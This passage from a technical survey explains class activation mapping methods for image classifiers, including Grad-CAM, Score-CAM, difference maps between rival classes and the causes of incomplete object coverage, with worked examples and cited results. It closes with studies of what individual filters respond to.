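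Zhou and colleagues also trained a version with global max pooling, which passes on only the largest response in each feature map. Its classification error was similar, at 13.9%, but its localisation error was 45.3%. They argued that average pooling encourages a network to find all the discriminative parts of an object, because every low response pulls the average down. With max pooling, a second part adds nothing to the logit unless it produces a stronger response than the first. Average pooling did localise better, but only by 2.3 percentage points, and box errors do not directly measure how much of the object the maps covered.

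Even with average pooling, the maps often highlighted only part of an object. They highlighted the head of a briard (a breed of dog) and of a hen, the plates of a barbell, and the bell in a bell cote. Maps of the same image also varied with the class. In a photograph labelled "dome", the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part of the building, and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

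In a collection of images of 200 bird species, boxes derived from class activation maps located the bird in 41.0% of images, compared with 5.5% by chance. Cropping the images to these boxes still improved classification. A classifier trained on the network's features identified 63.0% of the birds from whole images, 67.8% from these crops and 70.5% from crops based on boxes drawn by people.

### Grad-CAM

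The original method needs a network in which pooling and a single linear layer follow the last feature maps. Many networks have several fully connected layers there instead, so no single weight links a feature map to a class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the missing weight with an average gradient:

α_ki = (1/Z) × Σ_xy ∂z_k / ∂f_i(x, y)

Each derivative measures how much the logit would change if filter i responded slightly more strongly in that cell. Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its weight α, adds up the results and sets negative totals to zero.

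For a network with average pooling and one linear layer, Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM, except for a constant factor and the removal of negative scores. Each cell contributes 1/Z of the average, so every derivative equals w_ki / Z. In the bird example, α is 1.5 for the head filter and 0.25 for the body filter, and the map is 6, 0, 1, 1, a quarter of the CAM values. Rescaling both maps removes this difference.

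In other networks, the local scores need not add up to the logit, because the gradients describe only how the logit responds to small changes near the current image. Averaging the gradients also discards position. If a stronger response to feathers in one corner would raise the logit and a stronger response in the opposite corner would lower it equally, the two effects cancel and the feather filter contributes nothing to the map.

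Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on VGG-16, a 16-layer network, without altering or retraining it. With one guess per image, Grad-CAM's localisation error was 56.5%, compared with 57.2% for CAM on a modified VGG-16. With five guesses, CAM did slightly better (45.1% against 46.4%). Grad-CAM's main advantage was that it avoided the modification, which had raised the classification error for a single guess from 30.4% to 33.4%.

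In a separate comparison, keeping the negative scores raised the localisation error from 59.7% to 75.0%. The researchers explain that negative scores often mark other objects. Treating every derivative as positive lowered the error slightly, to 58.2%, but made the map a less accurate account of the logit, because filters that count against the class then appear as evidence for it.

Grad-CAM can reveal what a classifier has learned. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, so the researchers checked the images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they balanced the training set, accuracy on new images rose from 82% to 90%. The check and the retraining together give stronger evidence that the network relied on gender than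 the maps do alone.

### Score-CAM and LayerCAM

A gradient can be close to zero even for a feature that matters, for example where the function has flattened out. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) also gives an example in which the feature map with the largest gradient weight highlighted an animal's head. When the network was shown only the area each map highlighted, that map raised the class score least.

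Score-CAM directly measures how each filter's feature map affects the class score. It enlarges the feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to values between 0 and 1, and multiplies the image by it, so that only the area where the filter responds stays visible. The network then computes the class score for this masked image, and the increase over the score for a blank image determines the filter's weight. Score-CAM adds up the weighted feature maps to produce the class activation map.

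Score-CAM needs one pass through the network per filter, or 1,024 passes for GoogLeNet-GAP. When Wang and colleagues masked half of each image according to its heatmap, the class score fell by an average of 31.5% with Score-CAM and 47.8% with Grad-CAM. The published algorithm uses a softmax to convert the increases in class score into weights, so every weight is positive, even for a filter that counts against the class.

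Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM locates objects less well when it uses them. *LayerCAM*, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, combines maps from several layers, from coarse to fine. It multiplies each cell's response by the gradient at that cell, if positive, rather than by the average gradient over the whole grid, so a filter can contribute to the map in one part of the image and not in another.

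### Subtracting a rival's map

All these maps explain a single class score, but the probabilities depend only on differences between logits. For classes a and b, subtracting one CAM equation from the other gives

z_a − z_b = (1/Z) × Σ_xy [M_a(x, y) − M_b(x, y)] + (b_a − b_b)

The difference between the two maps therefore breaks down the difference between the two logits exactly, location by location. It can be computed as a single map with weights w_ai − w_bi, so any filter that both classes weight equally contributes nothing.

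Suppose the head filter has a weight of −1 and the body filter a weight of 1 for a rival water bird. The rival's map is −4, 0, 4, 4, and its logit is 1. Subtracting this map from the first species' map leaves 28 in the head cell and zero everywhere else. The average over the four cells is 7, which equals the difference between the logits, 8 and 1. If the logits include no constants, the head alone makes the first species about 1,100 times as probable as the rival.

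An ordinary CAM also contains a component that has no effect on the prediction. Adding 5 to every class's weight for the body filter would raise all the logits by 10 and leave every probability unchanged, but the first species' map would become 24, 0, 24, 24, with the body as bright as the head. Two networks that give identical probabilities for every image can therefore produce quite different CAMs, although their difference maps would be the same.

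Comparing classes in this way predates the current methods. In *Class Activation Map Generation by Representative Class Selection and Multi-Layer Feature Fusion*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2019) observed that ordinary CAMs leave out the cues that separate pairs of classes, and that maps for different pairs complement one another. Prabhushankar and colleagues built their spoonbill and flamingo comparison on Grad-CAM's weighting of feature maps.

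*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) turned the subtraction into a general method for telling similar classes apart. The researchers found that most pairs of classes have dissimilar weights, but that each class tends to have a few others with weights close to its own. Grad-CAM produced nearly identical maps for two blue birds, the blue grosbeak and the grandala, and both maps focused on the body. Using the difference between the logits moved the highlight to the wings, whose colour distinguishes the species.

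Finer-CAM uses z_a − γ × z_b, where γ (0.6 by default) controls how much of the rival's score to subtract. The final map averages comparisons with three similar classes. With a single rival in the bird example, the map would be 26.4, 0, 1.6, 1.6, so a little of the body remains. This map breaks down the adjusted score exactly, but that score equals the difference between the logits only when γ = 1.

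The subtraction must come before negative scores are set to zero. Otherwise the rival's score of −4 at the head becomes 0, and the head's score in the difference map falls from 28 to 24. Rescaling each map before subtracting causes a bigger error. The body would then score 0.17 in one map and 1 in the rival's, so it would look like strong evidence for the rival although it favours neither species. Zhang and colleagues found that subtracting finished heatmaps gave noisy results.

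The Finer-CAM paper tested its method by hiding the 5% of pixels that were brightest in the map and measuring how much more the correct class's probability fell than its closest rival's. On a set of 525 bird species, the difference was 0.174 with Grad-CAM and 0.192 with Finer-CAM. The gain is modest, and the test favours a method that looks for differences between classes. On a standard test that tracks only the correct class, the two methods were almost level (0.079 and 0.076, where lower is better). The share of the map's brightness that fell inside the box around the object rose from 58.2% to 62.9% on the 200-species bird collection, but only from 56.1% to 56.5% on cars.

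As with the spoonbill, the highlighted part depends on which species the bird is compared with. For an Andean siskin, a yellow finch, Grad-CAM highlighted the yellow neck and chest. Comparisons with three similar species highlighted the wing in one case, the head in another and the back in the third.

*CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) measured how often ordinary class activation maps fail to separate classes. The study compared the brightest 5% of pixels in the maps for the two classes a network rated most likely, using five CAM methods, four convolutional networks and two image collections. Most of the methods failed a lenient test, which required the typical overlap to be below half.

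Their remedy averages the gradients of the classes that the network most often confuses with the target, then removes the part of the target's gradient that lies along that average. Their maps overlapped less, but this operation does not always remove shared evidence. In the bird example, with one rival, it changes the target's weights for the head and body from 6 and 1 to 3.5 each, which makes the body as bright as the head. This happens because the rival's weight for the head is negative, so the two sets of weights point in partly opposite directions and the correction adds weight to the body.

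Another option is to explain the probability instead of the logit. The gradient of p_k gives a map equal to p_k times the difference between M_k and the probability-weighted average of all the classes' maps. If only two classes are plausible, this is a constant times their difference map, with no need to choose the rival class. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) reimplemented this approach and also obtained good results on vision transformers, though some map methods needed small changes.

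### Current methods and transformers

*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers that propose or analyse CAM-style maps. Most of the methods still multiply feature maps by weights and add them up, and they differ mainly in the layer they use and how they calculate the weights. gScoreCAM is one of the faster alternatives to Score-CAM. It uses gradients to select the most relevant filters and runs about eight times faster on CLIP, a model trained on images and captions.

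Vision transformers need a different method. They cut an image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information between tokens from anywhere in the image. Eshghi and colleagues point out that attention weights show how tokens exchange information, but not which tokens matter to the output. Some methods therefore work backwards through the attention layers, and the connections that bypass them, to trace what the output depends on. Leem and Seo selectively combine the gradients from the classification output to each attention layer.

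The review does not find one best method. Researchers test their maps with different layers, thresholds and ways of masking images, so many published scores are not comparable. Eshghi and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM and similar methods as a quick first check, because these need only one forward and one backward pass. They also warn about maps that draw on a second model. If a method sharpens a classifier's maps with the Segment Anything Model, which is trained to outline objects, the outlines partly reflect what that model has learned about objects.

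## Why the map covers only part of the object

A heatmap may show only a bird's head because the filters do not respond to the body at all, or because they do respond to it but that response is lost when the feature maps are turned into the heatmap.

Sun, Zhang and Barnes (2021), in *Inferring the Class Conditional Response Map for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, took an ordinary classifier's class activation maps for the PASCAL VOC training images and kept every position with a score above zero. These positions covered 84% of the object pixels. In a photograph of sheep, for example, the heads were bright and the bodies faint, but the bodies still had positive scores. The parts that look missing therefore seem mostly to have low scores rather than none. However, the 84% figure doesn't account for how much background also scored above zero, and a map with positive scores everywhere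 would reach 100%.

Sun and colleagues also brought out the faint parts without retraining. They cut each image into four at the map's centre of mass and ran each piece through the classifier. Then they painted over the brightest areas, ran the pieces again and added up the maps. The sheep's bodies now stood out. The researchers think that a strong response to the head suppresses other responses in earlier layers, but they did not trace this through the network. Rescaling each map to its highest score could explain part of the effect. In the water-bird example, the local scores were 24 for the head, 0 for the water and 4 for each body cell. Without the head, the highest score is 4, so the body appears at full brightness even though its scores have not changed. The new map also comes from a different input, an image of the bird without its head.

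### Small areas and large weights

In *Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Bae, Noh and Kim (2020) look for the cause of the map's partial coverage in three steps: pooling, weighting and thresholding. They illustrate the problem with pooling using two filters, one for a bird's head and one for its body.

| | Head filter | Body filter |
|---|---|---|
| Highest response | 64.7 | 59.2 |
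| Average over all cells | 2.5 | 9.9 |
| Weight for the class | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Contribution to the logit | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| Highest value in the map | 2.6 | 0.6 |

The two filters respond about equally strongly, but the head is much smaller than the body. Global average pooling divides both totals by the same number of cells, so the head filter has a much lower average. If the two parts contribute equally to the class score, the head filter's weight must be four times as large. The map multiplies that weight by the individual responses instead of the average, so the head's peak is more than four times as high as the body's.

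The map is still an exact breakdown of the logit. The body's contribution is as large as the head's, but it is spread thinly over many cells. A threshold at 20% of the maximum, or 0.52, would keep only the strongest body cells.

Bae and colleagues illustrate this compensation by the weights but do not measure it across a network's filters. The linear classifier with fixed, redundant features described earlier would do the opposite. Each of its weights grows in proportion to the average response it multiplies, so the head's and body's weights would be in the ratio 2.5 to 9.9. The body would supply 94% of the margin, and its peak in the map would be 3.6 times as high as the head's.

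Under other conditions, a linear classifier does compensate for a feature's smaller values by giving it a larger weight. Halving a feature's values doubles its weight if each feature adds evidence that the other lacks, the two together still leave some errors, and training runs to the optimum with no penalty on large weights. It is unclear which case is closer to a real network, where training also changes the filters. The head filter may also have a large weight simply because the head, unlike the body, distinguishes the species.

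In *CAM Back Again*, Yasuki and Taki (2024) studied three recent convolutional networks with large filters, trained on the 200-species bird collection, and plotted each filter's weight against the share of the image where it responded. In ConvNeXt and SLaK, filters with large positive or negative weights tended to have small active areas, as the compensation argument predicts. RepLKNet did not show this pattern clearly, although its large-weight filters still produced more local maps than its small-weight ones.

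However, SLaK showed a similar pattern before any training. Its plot of average responses against random weights was a round cloud centred on zero, in which large weights rarely coincide with large responses because both are rare. Random weights cannot be compensating for anything, so the pattern in the trained networks is only weak evidence that training causes compensation.

Bae and colleagues propose averaging each feature map only over the cells where the filter is active. In VGG-16, they set the cut-off at 10% of the filter's highest response. They count a bird as located if the predicted and true boxes have an intersection over union of at least half. When the network was given the correct class, the share of birds it located rose from 53.7% to 64.1%. The change requires retraining, and classification accuracy also rose, from 70.0% to 74.9%, so the improvement in localisation may come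 partly from better features.

### Negative weights inside the object

A filter with a negative weight lowers the map's values wherever it responds. Such filters often respond to the object as well as the background, which can hide parts of the object. Bae and colleagues give the example of a filter that responds to cats' bodies and has a negative weight for "dog". Because dogs' bodies look similar, the filter also responds to them and makes them fainter in the map for "dog".

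The researchers made one map from the filters with positive weights and another from those with negative weights, then calculated how much of each map's active area lay inside the true bounding box. The two distributions were almost identical, both for birds and for ImageNet.

The map covers only part of the object partly because, as shown earlier, the gradients for one filter's weights add up to zero across the classes. The average of these weights therefore stays close to its starting value, which is usually near zero, and weight decay moves it closer to zero. If a filter for brown feathers has positive weights for some species, it must have negative weights for others, some of which may also be brown.

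The remedy is to set negative weights to zero when drawing the map, which needs no retraining. This raised the share of birds located from 53.7% to 64.3%, but the share of ImageNet objects only from 59.7% to 60.4%. Bae and colleagues suggest that ImageNet photographs more often contain several objects, and that filters with negative weights then tend to respond to the other objects. The altered map also describes the prediction less accurately, because it leaves out evidence that lowered the score and so no longer adds up to the logit.

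The sign of a weight is also partly arbitrary, since adding the same amount to a filter's weight for every class changes the map but not the probabilities. Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, tried to remove this ambiguity. They froze a trained classifier and trained a second final layer on the same feature maps, with a separate yes-or-no output for each class. Adding the same amount to every class's weight would change this layer's outputs, so a negative weight does count against the class. They then drew the map using only this layer's positive weights.

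The effect on ordinary CAMs was small. In the ResNet-50 network, the share of ImageNet images given both the right name and a correct box rose from 47.7% to 49.4%. In VGG-16 it stayed at 43.1%. With Grad-CAM, the share rose by 7.6 percentage points in VGG-16 but fell by 0.8 in ResNet-50. The arbitrary part of the weights therefore seems to explain little of why ordinary CAMs are incomplete. The new maps also describe a layer that plays no part in the network's prediction.

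Yasuki and Taki found that negative weights matter less when the feature maps cover the whole object. In ConvNeXt, maps made only from negatively weighted filters located 66.6% of the birds, almost the same as the 67.3% located with only positively weighted filters. In RepLKNet, the negatively weighted filters were mostly inactive, and maps made from them located 30.9% of the birds, compared with 79.0% for the positively weighted filters. The best RepLKNet model located 91.0% of the birds with an ordinary CAM, compared with 73.2% for a ResNet.

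The researchers also made maps without class weights, using the first principal component of the feature maps, which is the pattern across filters that accounts for the most variation between positions. In RepLKNet, these maps located 93.6% of the birds, so the features contained the whole animal. In SLaK, they located only 30.5%. SLaK has even larger filters (51 cells wide instead of 31), so filter size alone cannot explain the difference. Results also ranged from 56% to 87% between RepLKNet models with different pretraining and image sizes.

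### Strong responses in the wrong direction

At each position, the responses of all the filters form a list of numbers, or vector, and so do a class's weights. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap between Classification and Localization for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, split each value in the map into three factors:

M_k(x, y) = ‖w_k‖ × ‖f(x, y)‖ × cos θ

The first factor is the length of the weight vector, which is the same everywhere in the map. The second is the length of the feature vector at that position, which measures how strongly the filters respond there overall. The third is the cosine similarity between the two vectors. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if the angle between them is larger than that.

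In the water-bird example, the weights for the head and body filters are 6 and 1, so the weight vector has a length of about 6.08. The head cell has responses (4, 0) and each body cell has (0, 4), so their feature vectors all have length 4. The cosine similarity to the weight vector is 0.99 for the head cell but only 0.16 for each body cell. Multiplying the two lengths by the cosine similarity gives the earlier scores of 24 for the head cell and 4 for each body cell.

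Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. In their examples, the feature vectors at birds' wings and bodies were long but pointed away from the class weights, so these parts were bright in a map of vector lengths and faint in the CAM. The researchers explain that training affects only the direction of the average feature vector, so the vectors at individual positions can point elsewhere as long as the average points towards the correct class.

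One method adds three terms to the training loss. The first raises the cosine similarity between the feature vectors and the class's weight vector where the feature vectors are long, which probably indicates an object, and lowers it where they are short. The second lengthens the feature vectors where the similarity is positive and shortens them where it is negative. The third randomly hides some of the strongest responses in an earlier layer and penalises any change in the final feature maps, which spreads the response over more of the object.

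On the bird collection, VGG-16 located 60.7% of the birds without these terms, 76.1% with the first, 81.9% with the first two and 93.2% with all three. When a correct box needed an intersection over union of 0.7 with the true box, instead of 0.5, the terms raised the share from 21.2% to 47.8%. The gain on ImageNet was smaller, from 62.0% to 69.2% at the 0.5 threshold.

These results confirm that direction matters for the map, but the retrained classifier may still not use the body to identify the species. In the earlier example, adding 5 to every species' weight for the body filter made the body as bright as the head without changing any probability. The same change raises the body's cosine similarity from 0.16 to 0.71, so training could lower the new loss by changing the weights in this way, and the localisation scores would not reveal it.

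### Thresholds and rescaling

The third problem Bae and colleagues identified is the threshold. Many filters respond most strongly in the same few cells, so the map has a very high peak there. A threshold set as a fraction of the maximum rises with this peak and cuts off the rest of the object. In one of their examples, such a threshold kept 23% of the positions in a sharply peaked map and 40% in a flatter one. They instead used a fraction of the 90th percentile, the value that 90% of the positions fall below, and this kept about 35% in both maps.

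The table shows how often their VGG-16 network located the object, given the correct class, with each of the three changes and some combinations.

| Change | Retraining needed | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 53.7% | 59.7% |
| Pooling over active cells only | Yes | 64.1% | 62.4% |
| Negative weights set to zero | No | 64.3% | 60.4% |
| Percentile threshold | No | 65.9% | 62.1% |
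| Negative weights set to zero and percentile threshold | No | 76.4% | 62.8% |
| All three changes | Yes | 80.7% | 62.7% |

In the fifth row, the network, its feature maps and its predictions are unchanged, yet it locates 76.4% of the birds instead of 53.7%. For birds, much of the missing area must therefore be lost after the last feature maps. The same two changes improve localisation on ImageNet by only about three percentage points. The researchers suggest that telling bird species apart depends on smaller regions, because the birds share features such as wings and feathers.

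The benefit of the percentile threshold depends on how researchers measure it. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, compared several ways of rescaling maps, choosing the best threshold for each and averaging the results over three networks. With ordinary CAMs, the percentile method raised the score on ImageNet from 62.4 to 63.6, but lowered it from 61.1 to 60.2 on birds and from 60.0 to 57.2 on OpenImages, another photograph collection. This suggests that much of the method's earlier gain on birds came from comparing it with a poorly chosen threshold.

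The usual method and the percentile method, as Kim and colleagues implemented it, both start by subtracting the map's lowest value, so a single very negative cell can distort the whole map. Suppose the bird's map has a fifth cell, also water, with a score of −16.

| Cell | Score | Divided by the maximum | Lowest value subtracted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| Body (two cells) | 4 each | 0.17 each | 0.5 each |
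| Water | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Water with the negative score | −16 | −0.67 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the first method keeps only the head, while the second keeps the head, the body and one of the water cells. In many real images, the second method produced a box around almost the entire picture. Rescaling alone can therefore make the same map cover too little of the object or too much. Subtracting a low percentile instead of the lowest value gave the best result on birds, 64.3.

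Lee, Kim and Shim (2022) argue in *Threshold Matters in WSSS* that the main obstacle in weakly supervised segmentation may be the use of one threshold for all images, not the incomplete coverage of the maps. They used the true object outlines to find the best threshold for each PASCAL VOC training image. These thresholds varied widely, even among photographs of dogs, and were often far from the usual 0.15. At 0.15, some maps covered too little of the dog and others spread well beyond it.

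One explanation for the variation between maps is average pooling, which can produce the same logit from very different maps. Local scores of 32, 0, 0 and 0 average 8, and so do four scores of 8. A threshold at 20% of the maximum keeps one cell in the first map and all four in the second, but the classification loss is the same for both.

One solution is to train a second network that classifies each pixel as background or as one of the classes named in the image's labels. It learns from outlines that a separate method has refined from ordinary CAMs. Because all the pixels in an object have the same target, the network produces flatter maps, and the outlines drawn from them depend less on the threshold. The mean intersection over union of the outlines rose from 54.3 to 65.3 before a final refinement step and from 66.3 to 72.2 after it.

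The gains were especially large for two classes. Compared with the sigmoid-free fine-tuning described earlier, the score rose from 41.9 to 62.8 for dining tables and from 54.2 to 63.1 for televisions. Televisions fit the researchers' argument well, because their best threshold varies greatly between images. Dining tables fit it less well, because their maps have very strong peaks and need a much lower threshold than usual, which is the familiar problem of incomplete coverage. The method also aims to even out the scores within an object, so its success does not show that coverage was unimportant.

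### Region-CAM

Cai and Abhayaratne (2025), in *Region-CAM*, changed only how the map is made, without retraining the classifier. At several layers, they calculated the gradient of the class score with respect to each filter's response at each position. They added up the positive gradients and combined the layers into one map. Then they grouped positions with similar feature vectors into ten clusters per layer and replaced each value in the map with its cluster's average, working from deep layers to shallow ones. The clusters from the shallow layers follow object edges closely, so the final map does too.

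With the same classifier and the best threshold for each method, the score on the PASCAL VOC training images rose from 46.5 with an ordinary CAM to 54.1 with the combined gradients and 60.1 after averaging. Averaged over all thresholds, the score still rose from 26.8 to 38.4, so the gain does not depend on picking the best threshold.

This is further evidence that a trained network contains far more of the object's outline than its CAM shows. However, the averaging gives a bird's whole body the same value if its feature vectors are similar, even if only one part affected the class score. Cai and Abhayaratne note that the shallow clusters supply boundaries that do not depend on the class. The fuller map is therefore better for outlining the bird but does not show that the classifier used the whole bird.

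### Classifying every cell

All the maps so far show the evidence for one chosen class. Karjauv instead applied the final layer separately to each cell of the last grid and recorded the class with the highest score there. This in effect treats the network as a multiple-instance learner, which is trained on groups of items where only the groups are labelled. Here, each image is a group and its cells are the items.

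Karjauv tested five pretrained networks on ImageNet. In each network, the correct class came first in at least one object cell in over 90% of the images. An object cell is any cell that overlaps the rectangle around the object, so some contain mostly background. The share of object cells where the correct class came first varied much more between networks. It was 33.7% in ResNet-50, 58.3% in ConvNeXt and 77.3% in MaxViT, which combines convolution with attention.

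ResNet-50 classified 80.3% of the images correctly even though most of its object cells scored higher for another class than for the correct one. The bird example shows how this can happen. Each body cell scored 4 for both the correct species and its rival, so a tiny change could give the rival the higher score there. The head cell scored 24 for the correct species and −4 for the rival, which gave the correct species the higher average.

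Averaging can also hide a correct local answer. On a grid of 7 by 7 cells, the correct class's lead of 24 in one cell is cancelled if another class leads by 0.5 in each of the other 48. Karjauv suggests that this explains many errors on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that image classifiers often get wrong. ResNet-50 classified only 7.2% of them correctly, but the correct class scored highest in at least one cell for 38.9% of them.

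Requiring only one correct cell is lenient, as Karjauv acknowledges, because it allows the network up to 49 different answers per image. That many random guesses among 1,000 classes would include the correct one in only about 5% of images, so chance alone doesn't explain the result. But extra guesses help a network that is already close to the right answer. ResNet-50's five guesses for the whole image included the correct class in 95.1% of ImageNet photographs, slightly more than the 94.3% with a correct object cell. On ImageNet-A, the five guesses included the correct class in 24.8% of images. The cells did better there, but they allowed many more answers.

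A cell can also give the correct class without containing the object. ImageNet-A has no bounding boxes, so a correct cell anywhere in the image counted. When Karjauv covered the object in ordinary ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50 still gave the correct class in at least one background cell in 28.7% of them. The ImageNet-A result therefore shows that the correct class is often the top prediction in at least one cell, but not that the network has recognised the object and averaging has hidden it.

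The method also works less well when the layers after pooling are more complex. Karjauv trained two versions of an 18-layer network, one with a single linear layer at the end and one with three layers. Their accuracy on whole images was similar, at 70.5% and 71.4%, but the share of correct object cells was 52.8% for the single-layer version and 16.3% for the three-layer version. This may be because the three-layer version relies on combinations of features from different places, which exist only after pooling. A part that looks uninformative by itself may still contribute to the prediction through such a combination.

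Karjauv tested whether a network can learn about things its labels leave out by creating 500,000 training images, each containing three to five geometric symbols. There were 20 kinds of symbol, and each image's label named just one of its symbols, chosen at random. An 18-layer network trained on these images matched the label about 26% of the time, which is what picking one of the visible symbols at random would achieve. Yet when the final layer classified each cell separately, it correctly named a symbol in 94% of the cells that contained one. A small vision transformer reached 63%, but this fell to 35.5% with further training.

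Average pooling and a single label therefore don't prevent a network from learning to recognise several objects in the same image. But each kind of symbol was the correct answer in some images, so the network had to learn all 20 to reduce its loss. A bird's body never has a label of its own, so the network may not need to learn it.

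## What single filters and small patches respond to

A class activation map adds up hundreds of feature maps, so it doesn't show what any one filter contributes. A bright spot on the bird's head could come from one filter for heads, from several filters for eyes and beaks, or from a filter for the contrast between feathers and water. Researchers also study filters one at a time, and some have built classifiers that use only very small patches.

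### Projecting a response back to the pixels

Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to picture what causes a strong response in a deep layer. They set all but one response in the layer to zero and traced that one back to the image, layer by layer, approximately reversing each of the network's operations. Max pooling discards the position of each maximum, so the method records these positions on the forward pass and uses them to put the values back. It then sets negative values to zero and applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally. The result resembles a small piece of the photograph in which the structures that contributed most to the response stand out.

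The researchers projected the nine strongest responses of each filter they examined. Second-layer filters responded to corners and to edges between colours, and third-layer filters to text or to textures such as mesh. Some fourth-layer filters responded to dogs' faces or birds' legs, and some fifth-layer filters to whole keyboards or dogs. The projections also showed that one fifth-layer filter was responding to the grass in the background, although the image patches that activated it most strongly seemed to have little in common.

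The fourth-layer pictures exaggerate dogs' eyes and noses, which fits Zeiler and Fergus's remark that such pictures show the discriminative parts. The evidence is indirect, though, because the projection starts from a filter's response and does not use the weights that connect the filter to a class. It shows what activates the filter, and training only makes it likely that this pattern helps separate some classes.

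Their second experiment tested the classifier itself. They slid a grey square over a photograph. At each position, they recorded the total response of the filter that had responded most strongly to the uncovered image, and the probability the classifier gave the correct class. They published three examples.

| Correct label | The strongest filter responds to | The prediction depends most on |
|---|---|---|
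| Pomeranian | The dog's face | The dog's face |
| Car wheel | Text on the car | The wheel |
| Afghan hound | Faces | The dog |

In the first of the three photographs, but not the other two, the filter with the strongest response picked out the part of the image that the prediction depended on. In the car photograph, that filter responded most strongly to the text on the car, but covering the wheel affected the classifier's output more than covering the text. The pomeranian photograph also contained a ball, and covering the dog's face changed the network's answer to "tennis ball". Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network was locating the objects and did not rely only on the surrounding scene. Three photographs can't establish this in general, but they show that the strongest filter response can be a poor guide to what the classifier uses.

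### Matching filters to object parts

Pictures of a filter's few strongest responses can also make the filter look more specialised than it is. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, checked this against PASCAL-Part, photographs in which people have outlined each object's parts. They used 105 parts, such as a cat's ear or a bicycle's saddle, from 16 classes. Their main network was AlexNet, trained first on ImageNet labels and then on boxes drawn around objects. Its last convolutional layer has 256 filters.

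They treated each filter as a part detector and counted every local peak in its feature map as a detection, located at the centre of the peak's receptive field. The receptive field is usually much larger than the part, so for each filter and part they fitted a formula that converted the field into a box with a better size and position. A detection was correct if its box and the true one had an intersection over union of at least 0.4. They also searched for the best combination of filters for each part, because different filters may respond to different views of it.

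The researchers scored the detectors by average precision, which is high only if a detector finds most examples of the part and rarely responds to anything else. They counted a part as present in the network if it scored above 30 out of 100. Even with this help, only 34 of the 105 parts passed. A horse's torso scored 72.3 and a cat's head 59.1, but a horse's ear only 6.6. Many more parts, 71 of the 105, had a combination of filters that found over half of their examples, so filters often respond to a part but also to much else.

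People then judged each filter by looking at the ten images of a class that activated it most strongly. On average, they linked 7% of the filters to a part of the object, 3% to background such as grass or road, and 10% to something else, such as a colour or a piece of a part. They could not name a pattern for most filters. One filter responded to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats.

### Removing filters

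To find out which filters the classifier used, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues set one feature map at a time to zero and measured the change in the correct class's score. For filter j, averaged over the images of a class, this is

δ_j = average of (score with all filters − score without filter j)

They called a filter discriminative for a class if its δ was more than twice the standard deviation of δ across the 256 filters. On average, nine filters per class met this criterion. That number alone is weak evidence, because about six filters would pass if the values were random noise around zero.

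Removing whole groups of filters gave stronger evidence. The average class score was 69.2 with all the filters. Removing the nine or so discriminative filters lowered it by 48.6, to 20.6, while removing the roughly 247 others lowered it by only 28.8, to 40.4. A few filters therefore mattered more than all the rest combined, though the rest still mattered. The two drops add up to more than the original score, so they are not separate shares of it.

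These filters respond to different parts of an object depending on its class. For bicycles, they respond mostly to the wheels, and some respond to one piece of a wheel, such as the bottom. For cats, most respond to parts of the head. For horses, very few respond to the head, and more respond to the legs and other parts of the body. The seven discriminative filters for cars respond to places all over the vehicle. A classifier can therefore use evidence from more than one small part of an object, even when that evidence comes from only a few filters.

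People could link 40% of the discriminative filters to a named part, compared with 7% of all filters. Another 30% of the discriminative filters responded to something else recognisable, mostly pieces or groups of parts, and 4% responded to background. The background figure may be low because the input images were cropped to the objects with only a narrow margin.

They also blacked out the parts themselves. Doors and wheels mattered most for cars, but windows mattered most for buses, whose wheels are often hidden in these photographs. Covering the torso lowered the score a lot for horses and cows but less for cats and dogs. The researchers suggest this is because pet photographs are often close-ups of the face and dogs' torsos vary greatly between breeds. Both explanations fit the earlier account of what makes a feature discriminative. However, a part's importance correlated strongly with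 its size (0.87), so the ranking may partly reflect how much of the image each black patch covered.

The main network was trained with boxes, but an AlexNet trained only on labels scored nearly as high for the presence of parts, averaging 23.2 across the 105 parts compared with 24.2 for the main network. A version trained to recognise scenes averaged 18.1. The team did not repeat the removal experiment on these other two networks.

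*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports a similar test on a network trained only with scene labels. The network's last convolutional layer had 512 filters. Removing the 20 most important filters for a class, such as "ski resort", reduced accuracy on that class almost to chance, while removing the other 492 instead left accuracy high. The same pattern held across 365 kinds of scene.

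### Concepts in single filters

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared filters with a much longer list of 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, drawn from several labelled image collections that they combined into one. For each filter, they found the threshold that only 0.5% of its responses exceeded, enlarged its feature maps to the size of the images, and marked the areas above the threshold. They compared these areas with the outlines of every concept. A filter counted as a detector for the concept it matched best if their intersection over union across the collection exceeded 0.04.

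This is a lenient standard, since the marked areas and the concept may overlap very little. Among filters whose image patches people could interpret consistently, people who looked at the patches accepted 71% of the resulting labels for the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet, but only 37% for the first. The early layers mostly contained detectors for colours and textures, while the last layer had more detectors for objects and parts. Networks trained on scenes had more kinds of detector than networks trained on ImageNet objects, perhaps because recognising a kitchen or a street depends on several objects. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors.

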